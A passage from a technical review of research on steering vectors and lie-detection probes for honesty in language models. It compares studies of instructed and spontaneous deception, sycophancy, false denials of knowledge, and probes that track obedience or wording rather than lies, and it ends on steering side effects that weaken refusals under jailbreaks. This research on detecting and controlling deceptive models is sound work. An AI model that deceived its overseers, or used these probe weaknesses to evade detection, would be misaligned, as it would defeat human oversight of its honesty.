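Finally, the odds of the correct answer changed by only 5% to 7% on average. Ying and colleagues report no comparison with random directions, which would show whether effects of this size are specific to a truth direction.

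### Truth cones

*From Directions to Cones* searches for truth directions through their effects on behaviour. The researchers showed Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models simple statements about cities, chemical elements and animals, and asked them to answer "Yes" if a statement was true and "No" if it was false. They then used a training procedure to look for up to five perpendicular directions with three properties. Adding a direction should make the model answer "Yes" to false statements, ablating it should make the model answer "No" to true ones, and neither should have much effect on unrelated tasks.

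The researchers call the result a truth cone. It consists of all weighted sums of the basic directions, with weights of zero or more. They tested 64 random combinations from each cone. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers that became wrong.

| Directions in the cone | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 100 | 100 |
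| 2 | 100 | 100 | 45.1 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 100 | 67.2 | 100 | 98.6 |
| 4 | 43.1 | 98.6 | 78.9 | 100 | 91.2 |
| 5 | 27.1 | 97.3 | 65.3 | 100 | 100 |

In the three larger models, even the five-direction cones changed nearly every answer. But the training procedure never separated truth from agreement. A direction that makes a model more inclined to say "Yes" would meet both behavioural goals, whether or not it has anything to do with truth. When the researchers did not restrict the output, the models sometimes answered "Sí" or "Nein", so the directions do more than favour one English word, but a general tendency to affirm or deny could also produce these answers. Questions such as "Is this statement false?" would help separate truth from agreement, because the truthful answer for a true statement would then be "No".

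Five perpendicular directions can also work through a single one. If the later layers respond only to the direction (1, 1, 1, 1, 1)/√5, each of the five axes has a component of 1/√5 along it. Pushing the activation along any axis would then have about 45% of the effect of an equal push along that direction, and any combination of the axes with non-negative weights and the same length would have at least as much. The axes would form a perfect five-dimensional cone even though the model's answer depends on only one direction. The researchers cannot exclude this because they did not trace what happened in later layers.

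In this example, ablating one axis would remove only part of the information, so successful ablation looks like stronger evidence for several causes. But ablation can also act like steering. If activations for both true and false statements have a component of about 10 along some direction, ablating that direction shifts them all by about −10 along it. The model may then say "No" because of this shift rather than because it has lost information about truth. The training procedure rewards such directions as much as genuine truth directions.

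The paper also cites the cone's low similarity to the difference of means as evidence of additional structure. In Gemma-2-9B, only one direction in each cone overlapped with the difference of means, with cosine similarities of 0.12 to 0.23. The other directions had similarities of around 0.000000001. Even random directions in a space of this size typically have similarities of around 0.02, so the search procedure probably forced these other directions to be perpendicular to the difference of means.

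### Steering one kind of deception with another

A more direct way to look for several causes is to build a vector in one context and steer with it in another. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) does this with Llama-3.1-70B. All its prompts state a fact and ask about it. Some also tell the model to be honest or to deceive, while others only give it an incentive to deceive. The paper distinguishes fabrication, where the model invents something, from omission, where it leaves out the relevant fact.

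For each kind of deception, he computed a difference of means at the last token of the prompt and subtracted it in layers 19 to 32 while the model answered. The table shows how deceptive another language model rated the answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Context | Deception | No steering | Vector from the same context | Vector from the other context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive only | Fabrication | 6.2 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
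| Incentive only | Omission | 49.7 | 14.0 | 17.4 |
| Instruction | Fabrication | 92.8 | 6.9 | 37.8 |
| Instruction | Omission | 80.2 | 14.3 | 40.2 |

Every vector reduced deception in the other context, which would be surprising if the two contexts had entirely separate causes. For fabrication without an instruction, the vector from instructed deception worked better than the one from fabrication itself. It was also better at making honest answers deceptive, raising the score to 84.8, compared with 45.9 for the fabrication vector. Under an instruction to deceive, however, the vector from instructed deception was clearly more effective. The results fit a shared cause together with something specific to instructions.

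The low starting score of 6.2 leaves little room to measure improvement, so Luikham also examined the few cases in which the model had fabricated an answer without being instructed to. The vector from instructed deception made 97% of these answers honest, compared with 86% for the vector from the uninstructed context itself and an average of 35% for random vectors. These figures are again averages, and both contexts used similar artificial scenarios, so flattery could still have its own mechanism.

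This result suggests that directions can influence the same behaviour even when they look geometrically unrelated. At the last token of the prompt, the directions from the two contexts were almost perpendicular in layer 35, with cosine similarities of 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission. When Luikham computed them from the model's answers instead, the similarities were 0.52 and 0.44. Layer 35 is just above the layers he steered, so the vectors he used may also have been nearly perpendicular.

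*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) likewise reports that flattering agreement and agreement with facts occupy distinct places in activation space but overlap in how they are steered. The main directions for each kind of agreement contained nearly equal shares of the steering direction's variance (a ratio of 0.94). Steering against flattery could therefore also make a model less willing to agree with users who are right.

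## A nonlinear representation, or one spread over layers

Poor estimates and context-specific mechanisms both leave room for a good honesty vector in at least some contexts. A third possibility is that adding a fixed vector at one layer is the wrong kind of edit, however well researchers choose the vector. Three different ideas are easily confused here:

- In a *nonlinear representation*, honest and dishonest activations lie on curved surfaces, so the push that turns one into the other depends on where the activation starts.
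- In a *nonlinear response*, honesty has the same direction everywhere in the layer, but later layers react to a push along it more strongly on some inputs than on others, as the local-response formula allows.
- In a *distributed representation*, several layers contribute to honesty, so an edit at one of them changes only part of it.

### A curved example

Suppose activations have two entries. Dishonest activations lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin and honest ones on a circle of radius 2, and the model answers honestly if the distance from the origin is more than 1.5. Making a dishonest activation honest takes a push straight outwards. In the three contexts below, the honest-minus-dishonest differences add up to (0, 1), so their average points in that direction. The last two columns show the result of adding (0, 1) to each dishonest activation.

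| Context | Dishonest | Honest | Difference | After adding (0, 1) | New distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | 2.00 |
| Role-play | (−0.8, 0.6) | (−1.6, 1.2) | (−0.8, 0.6) | (−0.8, 1.6) | 1.79 |
| Flattery | (0.8, −0.6) | (1.6, −1.2) | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.89 |

The vector works in two contexts and backfires on flattery. More data would not help, because (0, 1) already points exactly along the average difference. Doubling the push would move the flattery activation across the circle to (0.8, 1.4), far enough out to count as honest, but it would also move the factual activation to (0, 3), further out than anything the model normally produces.

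With a nonlinear response, by contrast, the differences would all point the same way and only their effects on the answer would vary.

A representation spread over layers can also produce uneven results. Suppose layer 10 lowers the margin for the honest answer by 1, and layer 20 lowers it by another 2 when the user seems to want agreement. An edit at layer 10 that raises the margin by 2 is then enough to produce the honest answer on neutral questions, but not when the user seems to want agreement. An edit that raises it by 4 is enough in both cases, so steering at one layer can work even when several contribute. It would fail if layer 20 overwrote layer 10's contribution.

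### Curveball steering

Raval, Song and colleagues (*Curveball Steering*, 2026) built a method for curved representations. They first tried to measure the curvature with autoencoders, networks that compress each activation into a short code and reconstruct it. For pairs of activations, they divided the length of the shortest path along the learned surface by the straight-line distance. Many of the ratios were well above 1, and the ratios differed between concepts.

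This is weaker evidence against a linear direction than it seems. The formula uses the straight-line distance between the codes, so a flat surface would also give a ratio other than 1 if the codes were on a different scale. And a concept can have a straight direction even if the activations lie on a curve, just as height does on a spiral staircase.

The steering method uses kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA):

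1. Collect activations from examples with and without the behaviour, and subtract the overall mean.
2. Compute the similarity of every pair of activations as k(x, y) = (x · y + γ)^p, with p equal to 2 or 3. This has the same effect as adding products of two or three entries to each activation as extra entries, but is much cheaper.
3. Find the main axes of variation in this enlarged space, and describe each activation by its coordinates on them.
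4. Average the coordinates of each group, and scale the difference between the averages to length one.
5. For each new token, convert the current activation to these coordinates, add α times the difference, and convert the result back to an activation.
6. Converting to coordinates and back loses some of the original activation. Calculate this loss for the unsteered activation and add it to the steered one.

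A straight step in the new coordinates corresponds to a curved path in activation space, so the direction and size of the change depend on the starting activation. With p = 1, the method reduces to ordinary linear PCA steering.

Raval and colleagues tested eight behaviours, none of which was honesty, on two models with fewer than four billion parameters. For the first four behaviours, the table shows the rise in the probability of the target answer, in percentage points. For the other four, it shows the rise in a score out of 100 given by another language model.

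| Behaviour | Llama-3.2-1B, Curveball | Llama-3.2-1B, linear | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting correction | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
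| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball did better on seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons, but linear steering did better on three of the four traits in Llama. The largest gap, 93.4 against 2.1, might reflect strong curvature, or the linear vector might have been applied at an unsuitable layer or strength. The results are averages, so they don't show whether Curveball left fewer inputs anti-steerable.

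To explain the gains, Raval and colleagues clustered the activations that lacked the target behaviour and computed a separate steering vector for each cluster, using the matching examples that showed the behaviour. These vectors lay far from the global one and also formed groups. But the analysis used Llama's data on accepting correction, the one multiple-choice behaviour on which Curveball did worse than linear steering.

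Clustering can also create such differences. Suppose the behaviour always adds (1, 0). For unrelated reasons, the second entry is 1 in half the examples without the behaviour and −1 in the other half, while it averages 0 in their partners with the behaviour. The cluster vectors are then (1, −1) and (1, 1), each at 45 degrees to the global vector (1, 0), although adding (1, 0) would produce the behaviour in every example. In *MetaSteer*, another context-dependent method, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) likewise warn that low similarity with one linear vector does not rule out a different fixed direction.

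### A varying push for truthfulness

Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, tested a simpler position-dependent push on truthfulness. They trained a quadratic probe, which scores an activation h as

f(h) = hᵀWh + w · h + b

where W is a matrix of weights for products of entries. They then steered along the probe's gradient, 2Wh + w, which changes with h. In the example with two circles, the squared distance from the origin is a perfect quadratic probe. Its gradient at (x, y) is (2x, 2y), and adding half of this doubles every dishonest activation, as required.

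In their most useful control, they fixed the push at its average over the training activations. If the quadratic probe had merely found a better fixed vector, this version would have worked equally well. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B on TruthfulQA, where the multiple-choice score is the share of questions on which the model assigns the highest probability to the true answer.

| Push | Truthful answers | Multiple-choice score |
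|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, varying | 41.6% | 35.4% |
| Quadratic, frozen | 38.6% | 33.7% |
| Difference of means | 39.5% | 33.8% |
| Linear probe | 38.1% | 33.8% |

Holding the push fixed removed the gain, which is some evidence that the best push varies between activations. But the varying push beat the difference of means by only about two points, which on the multiple-choice score is close to the variation between runs. The gap was larger for flattery, where the varying push reduced the measure of flattering answers by 0.078, compared with 0.040 for a difference of means. Curvature of this size would explain modest differences in how well steering works more easily than it would explain frequent reversals.

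### Linear and nonlinear probes

If honesty had a strongly curved representation, nonlinear probes should detect it better than linear ones. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, found no such advantage for correctness. Linear probes separated right from wrong answers to the same TruthfulQA questions with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 across 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Other classifiers, including nearest neighbours and a support vector machine that can learn curved boundaries, scored within 0.02 of the linear probe in the nine models where they were compared.

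They also tried representing each group of answers, correct and incorrect, by two or three cluster centres instead of one. This lowered the AUROC by 0.013 to 0.024, which suggests that each group forms a single cluster and that the two clusters differ mainly in their means. A fixed steering vector suits this arrangement well.

However, Cho and colleagues compared the classifiers after reducing the activations to a few directions chosen for their linear relationship with correctness. If two groups had the same mean but different shapes, like full circles of different sizes, this step could discard the difference before the nonlinear classifiers were applied. Testing a narrow range of questions can also hide curvature. If all the questions in the earlier example had activations near (0, 1) or (0, 2), a straight line would perfectly separate the honest activations from the dishonest ones.

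Cho and colleagues then steered Qwen2-7B along the linear probe's direction on 617 held-out questions. The error rate was 56% without steering, 61% with the strongest push away from correctness and 52% with the strongest push towards it. The two extremes differed by 9.1 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for a random direction and 0.3 for a perpendicular one. Five other models gave similar results. The direction therefore affects the answers, but steering towards correctness lowered the error rate by only about four points. Many errors on TruthfulQA may also be sincere mistakes rather than lies.

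Cho and colleagues note that steering along one direction does not show how many directions matter. To estimate that number, they swapped parts of the activations between correct and incorrect examples, and found that at most five dimensions captured the effect on predicted correctness in the five models they tested. They also removed the correctness direction, but measured only whether a probe could still detect correctness. The result shows that the probe depends on that direction, but does not establish that the model uses it.

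*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) provides more evidence for linear control. Steering with differences of means switched almost all of the models' true-or-false labels, except in Qwen.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compared several lie-detection probes on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The test lies included claims to be human, denials of knowing a user's gender and wrong answers to hazardous questions. The average AUROC was 0.47 for a linear probe and 0.42 for a quadratic one, both below chance, so a more flexible probe did not solve the problem of detecting unfamiliar kinds of lies. These poor results are weak evidence about whether the representation is linear, because training a probe on one kind of lie may not prepare it to detect another.

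### Why linear reading does not establish a linear cause

Information can be linearly readable from a model's activations along a direction the model doesn't use to choose its answer. The model may use the same information in a nonlinear way, or the probe may detect a by-product of the decision. For example, in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-2-2B about real places and about invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe and a difference of means each distinguished the two perfectly. Adding that difference of means to the activations made the model invent more answers, not fewer.

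A second direction, based on cautious openings such as "Unfortunately", also separated the two groups almost perfectly. Adding it reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40%. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.11, so even perfect detection had done little to narrow down the direction. Inventing an answer is not necessarily lying, but the same problem could affect a probe for lies.

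Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (*Decodability is Not Causality*, 2026) examined which parts of a truth probe matter to the model's answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few features, each with its own direction. Gemma-2-9B judged factual statements after being told to answer deceptively. Removing features that both the probe and the answer were sensitive to changed up to 27% of answers. Removing features that mattered mainly to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

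The gap was smaller in repeated runs (10.5% against 5.9%). Some gap was to be expected, because Tiwari and colleagues selected the shared features partly for their estimated effect on the answer. In one test, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False". The features therefore influenced the answer, but removing them did not make the model honest.

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes for various concepts to directions with a large effect on later layers. This improved steering substantially, while median classification accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Part of what an ordinary probe detects may therefore be irrelevant to the output.

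Even near-perfect probe scores can reflect how researchers made the data. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained one version of each of five models on correct answers and another on incorrect answers. Linear probes distinguished the versions with AUROCs of at least 0.9997. But scores fell to 0.52–0.59 on reworded questions, and probes could also distinguish two versions trained on data unrelated to honesty. Steering with the fitted direction had small, inconsistent effects and often produced garbled text.

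Successful steering is stronger evidence than a good probe, but *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that it establishes only a way to control the model.

### Truth directions at different layers

Poulis and colleagues trained a separate probe at every layer on nine kinds of statements to find where truth becomes linearly readable. Some statements were simple factual claims, with or without negation. Others required arithmetic or counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. They tested four models but focused on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers.

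Probes for simple facts were almost perfect from layer 4, but probes could read truth in arithmetic and longer counting tasks only in much later layers. But between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general truth direction for about 10%. By layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more. A vector taken from layer 7 could therefore steer plain and negated statements in opposite directions, even if a vector from a later layer steered both correctly.

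For simple facts, adding the instruction "Is the following correct?" also changed the probe directions, making them almost perpendicular to those found without it. Different wordings of the instruction gave similar directions. A steering vector built from statements without an instruction may therefore work poorly when a user asks the model to judge a claim.

None of this shows that truth is distributed over layers in a way that rules out steering at a single layer. Truth may become readable at different depths for different tasks and still be available for all of them later in the residual stream. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts. A single edit at that depth might work for both sums and facts, if later layers still use the information.

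Results on the hardest tasks are more difficult to interpret. For three-step arithmetic after "Is the following correct?", even a probe trained on that task reached only 0.59. The model may not have known which results were correct, or it may have represented their correctness nonlinearly or at other tokens. Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot exclude a nonlinear or distributed representation. They also didn't analyse the models' answers or steer the models, so the changing directions might reflect new computation or the same information in a different form.

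The best depth for detecting lies also varied between datasets in tests by Moustafa and colleagues. Moving the linear probe from 20% to 66% of the model's depth raised its AUROC from 0.76 to 0.84 on attempts to convince a user of something false, but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.31 on wrong answers to hazardous questions. When they asked the model whether its last response was deceptive and trained a new probe on each dataset, the scores were similar at both depths. The information was therefore present at both depths, but the depth affected how well a direction learned from other lies could detect it.

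### Steering several layers

Steering can test more directly whether the representation is spread over layers. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) compared steering at one layer with steering spread over many. They computed a separate honesty vector for each layer and varied the steering strength along a bell curve, strongest near a chosen layer and weaker on either side. The table shows honesty scores on MASK, the test of lying under pressure.

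| Model | No steering | One layer | Many layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |

In the two Qwen models, steering one layer made the model less honest on average, while steering many layers made it more honest. Steering many layers worked better than both alternatives in six of the seven models. In Mistral, steering one layer worked better.

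The Qwen results fit a distributed representation, but other explanations are possible. Góral and colleagues chose the layer and strength using a quarter of the questions, and the drops of about 2.5 points might reflect an unlucky choice. If each layer's vector contained different errors, combining many vectors would also average out some of those errors, even if a perfect vector at a single layer could control honesty. With the total strength held equal, the bell curve beat uniform and random allocations in two models, but all of these allocations spread the steering over several layers. Mistral's gain of almost 22 points and the gains that Herbster and colleagues achieved at one layer of Llama-3.3-70B show that editing a single layer can produce a large average effect.

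## Interference from correlated features

Even if a single direction controls honesty in every context, a steering vector may also move other features, like w in the example where steering backfired on flattery. The other features can get into the push in two ways:

- *A confound in the contrast data.* The vector includes a feature that accompanies honesty in the examples, such as obedience. Pairs in which honesty and obedience vary independently would remove it.
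- *Overlap inside the model.* The model's direction for honesty is not perpendicular to its direction for some other feature. Even a perfect estimate of the honesty direction then changes the other feature, whatever data the researchers use.

### Lie detectors that track obedience

The best evidence that honesty data contain confounds comes from lie detection. For *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an assistant, even if it fits the character's beliefs.

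Every false answer follows a character's prompt and every true one follows the assistant's, so a probe could get a perfect score on these answers by recognising the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed the true and false answers after the same character's prompt. The probe then has to distinguish a conspiracy theorist who says the Moon landing was real from one who says the government filmed it in Hollywood.

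After such a prompt, the true answer is also the less likely one, contradicts the character's belief and disobeys the instruction to play the character. To find out which of these features mislead probes, the researchers built three more datasets, each of which sets truth against one of them:

- *Likelihood.* The model plays a quiz that awards points for wrong answers. After a run of rewarded wrong answers, the next wrong answer is more probable than the right one.
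- *Persona belief.* The prompt describes Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and tells the model that it may agree or disagree with her. The true reply gives 42 and the false one gives 13.
- *Compliance.* The prompt demands a number in square brackets. Asked for 7 + 6, the true reply is "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the false reply is "[11]", which follows it.

They tested eight linear probes from earlier work, one of them in two versions. The table shows the AUROCs for Llama, with each probe described by its training data.

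| Training data | Role-play, original prompts | Role-play, same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Zou and colleagues) | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Similar instructions, logistic regression | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
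| Stories with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| One pair: "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| One pair: "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
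| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every earlier probe failed at least one of the last three tests. On the compliance test, all but one ranked false answers above true ones, and the exception's ranking was exactly reversed on persona belief. The "Did you lie?" probe dropped from 0.901 to 0.328 when both role-play answers followed the character's prompt. It scored 0.991 when both followed the assistant's prompt, so pairing an answer with a prompt that had not produced it does not by itself explain the drop.

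Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe, which is also linear, on true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, in plain and negated form. They also included questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly. For example, one prompt tells the model always to answer "No" and then asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both replies and label "Yes" as honest, although the model gives "No" more than 99% of the probability. In these examples, the true answer is therefore unlikely and violates the instruction.

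The perfect score on the compliance test is unsurprising because the researchers designed the training data to achieve it. The role-play result is more informative because the training data contained no characters. Even without the chemical symbols, adding the forced wrong answers to the chat version of the older probe raised its AUROC on role-play with the same prompt from 0.885 to 0.975. One direction can separate true from false answers for many characters, so the failures of the earlier probes are weak evidence against the detection claim.

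However, the new probe may track truth rather than honesty. Von Klinski and colleagues discarded questions that the assistant answered wrongly, so every lie in the data is also a factual error. Their three tests also do not cover every confound. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three tests but only 0.171 on role-play with the same prompt.

### Lies and honest denials in the same words

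A probe can also pick up the wording of a reply. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) had each model play deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a fact checker. They computed a direction by subtracting the mean activation for the honest characters from the mean for the deceptive ones. They then added characters who falsely deny knowing something, along with honest counterparts.

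The hardest test came from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that models produced themselves. In it, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question although it has shown elsewhere that it knows. On Llama-3.3-70B, the direction built from the new characters flagged 88% of these lies. It also flagged 95% of honest denials but none of the honest claims to know, so it was responding to the denial, whether or not the denial was true.

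Al Zami and colleagues then compared only replies with the same wording, such as "I do not know the answer." On these replies, persona directions did little or no better than random ones on most models. The researchers also built a *knowledge direction* from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They put the same denials after both sets of questions and took the difference of means, so the wording of the reply could not affect the direction. The table shows AUROCs on replies with matching wording. The last column gives the 97.5th percentile for random directions.

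| Model | Best main persona direction | Knowledge direction | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction separated lies from honest denials on Llama and Mistral, and narrowly on Qwen. It did not separate them on Gemma, where the test had only 34 lies and matched only the opening sentence. A persona direction also beat the random directions on Mistral, so such directions do not always depend on wording alone.

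Even with matched replies, the lies respond to questions the model can answer and the honest denials to questions it cannot, so the direction could reflect the topic or form of the question. A text classifier could tell the answerable training questions from the unanswerable ones 95% of the time. Even a perfect knowledge direction would not be an honesty direction, because a model that can answer a question is lying if it denies this but honest if it answers correctly.

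### From confounded probes to uneven steering

These results show that the data behind many probes are confounded, but not that the confounds make steering uneven. A difference-of-means vector from such data would include the confounding feature, but later layers might ignore that feature or respond to it the same way on every input. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) also reports vectors that detect a concept well but consistently suppress it when added to the activations. Finding out how a confound affects behaviour therefore requires a steering test.

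Al Zami and colleagues ran a small steering experiment on Llama, using 27 role-play scenarios in which the model had a reason to hide an unfavourable fact. Adding their persona direction, which points towards deception, lowered disclosure from 0.48 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The direction without the new characters did the same, while two random directions had no clear effect. Steering towards honesty raised disclosure to 0.61, but the 95% interval for the change had a lower bound of zero.

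The steered answers took on the manner of the deceptive characters, so the vector may have worked through their style of speaking. The test also used only one answer per scenario, judged by one AI assistant, and did not compare the vector with one free of the known wording confound. It shows that a vector with this confound can change disclosure, but not that the confound makes the effect uneven.

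Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested how a correlated topic affects steering, although not for honesty. They built vectors for ten concepts from two sets of examples, one with a natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of the examples from one group of topics. The skewed examples lowered the steering score, which combines concept expression, relevance and fluency, from 0.565 to 0.306. The vectors from these examples had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction. Removing their component along that direction raised the score to 0.583, so the topic confound caused the loss.

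Their own method, which needs no topic labels, keeps directions along which examples of the target concept vary more than examples of other concepts. It scored 0.543 on the skewed data. But the researchers deliberately planted a strong confound, and the scores are averages, so a weaker confound in honesty data might do less harm or affect only some inputs.

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, show that a confound can help on some inputs and hurt on others. They asked Llama-3.2-1B whether a premise entailed a conclusion or contradicted it. The model always answered "entailment". This was correct when the premise was that Bob is Alice's friend and the conclusion was that Alice is Bob's friend, but incorrect when the premise was that a woman is married to Bob and the conclusion was that she could be married to herself.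 Their steering vector was the mean activation on correct answers minus the mean on incorrect ones. Since the correct answers were all on entailment examples and the incorrect ones all on contradictions, the vector mostly represented a preference for one label over the other.

The vector raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when used only on contradictions, but lowered it from 99.6% to 40.4% on rules the model already handled correctly. On other reasoning tests, raising the logit of the "contradiction" label had much the same effect as the steering vector. This preference for one label resembles the answer preferences that Tan and colleagues found, but it came from the contrast data. An honesty vector would have the same fault if the honest answer in most of its training pairs were "No".

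### Three concepts in two dimensions

Decorrelated data would not remove overlap between feature directions inside the model. As Braun explains, if two directions are not perpendicular, moving an activation along one also changes its component along the other. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that some overlap is unavoidable once a model represents more independent concepts than its activations have dimensions. Its example is three concepts in two dimensions, where at most two directions can be perpendicular to each other.

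Suppose the directions for honesty, bluntness and hesitation are (1, 0), (0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, 0.87), and the activation's dot product with each direction gives the strength of that feature. Adding the honesty direction raises honesty by 1, but it also raises bluntness by 0.5 and lowers hesitation by 0.5. Adding (1, −0.58) instead raises honesty by 1 and leaves bluntness unchanged, but it lowers hesitation by 1, twice as much as before. If hesitation helps the model admit ignorance on some questions, either addition could make its answers to those questions less honest, even though the honesty direction is exactly right.

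Overlaps can be much smaller with thousands of dimensions, because random directions are nearly perpendicular. Some concepts must overlap if there are enough of them, but it doesn't follow that honesty overlaps strongly with anything important.

Gao and colleagues also propose a geometry for steering single inputs. Each concept keeps a fixed linear direction, but the best steering vector for an input runs from its current activation to one that would give a fluent answer expressing the concept. They call this line the central axis. It combines several concept directions, whose components perpendicular to the axis cancel out. In practice, a steering vector deviates from the axis, and they describe this deviation in a plane perpendicular to it. In some sectors of the plane, the deviation helps the concept appear, and in others it delays or suppresses the concept.

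They argue that the axis shows how large the deviation is, but not whether it falls in a helpful sector, because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same axis. In the example above, the hesitation direction equals the bluntness direction minus the honesty direction. A difference of (−0.5, 0.87) could therefore mean more hesitation, or more bluntness and less honesty.

Gao and colleagues tested the hypothesis with 100 concepts from text, code and maths on Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B. When they shrank the part of a steering vector perpendicular to the axis, the concept appeared only at higher strengths, but the output also stayed coherent up to higher strengths. They expected that if the axis does not determine the sector, inputs with similar axes would not respond similarly to steering, and they found a correlation of −0.034. A noisy measure of steerability would also give a correlation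 near zero. Even if the axis cannot predict the outcome, a weak trial of steering on the same input might.

The paper attributes uneven steering to the geometry of representations, not only to imperfect vectors. If that is correct, steering could remain uneven even with excellent data. But each concept still has one fixed direction under this hypothesis, so it gives no reason to reject a linear honesty direction.

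### Yielding to pressure and accepting evidence

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, compared two behaviours related to honesty: dropping a correct answer because the user objects without giving a reason, and correcting a wrong answer after seeing evidence. In the models they studied, the steering directions for the two behaviours pointed partly the same way, and many of the same neurons and attention heads contributed to both.

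Steering a model against yielding to pressure could also discourage justified corrections. Training Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure had this effect on one fact-checking dataset, where it lowered the rate of unsupported changes by 32.9 percentage points and the rate of justified corrections by about 50 points.

Ma and colleagues then made the two directions perpendicular before steering. This improved selectivity only modestly, and the gain depended on the model. But both behaviours involve changing an answer after a second message, so the examples may have given the two directions a common component. Some of the apparent overlap inside the model could therefore come from another confound in the data.

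### Side effects on refusal

A steering vector that moves other features should also change behaviours its designers did not target. Such side effects show how much a vector can affect besides its target, but they are only indirect evidence about uneven honesty, because a vector could change a model's refusals without making its honesty less even.

Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, distinguish three kinds of specificity. A steering vector has general specificity if the model stays fluent and keeps unrelated abilities, control specificity if closely related behaviour stays intact, and robust specificity if that behaviour also stays intact under unusual conditions. They tested vectors meant to stop models from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a prop knife for a play. The closely related behaviour was refusing requests that are actually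 harmful.

The table shows the effects of steering with a difference-of-means vector, in points out of 100. The training data included refusals of harmful requests to make the vector less likely to weaken refusals. In the last column, the harmful requests came with *jailbreaks*, texts designed to bypass a model's safeguards.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety on harmful requests | Safety with jailbreaks |
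|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +8 | −4 | −28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +10 | −2 | −16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +32 | −8 | −15 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +18 | +4 | −16 |

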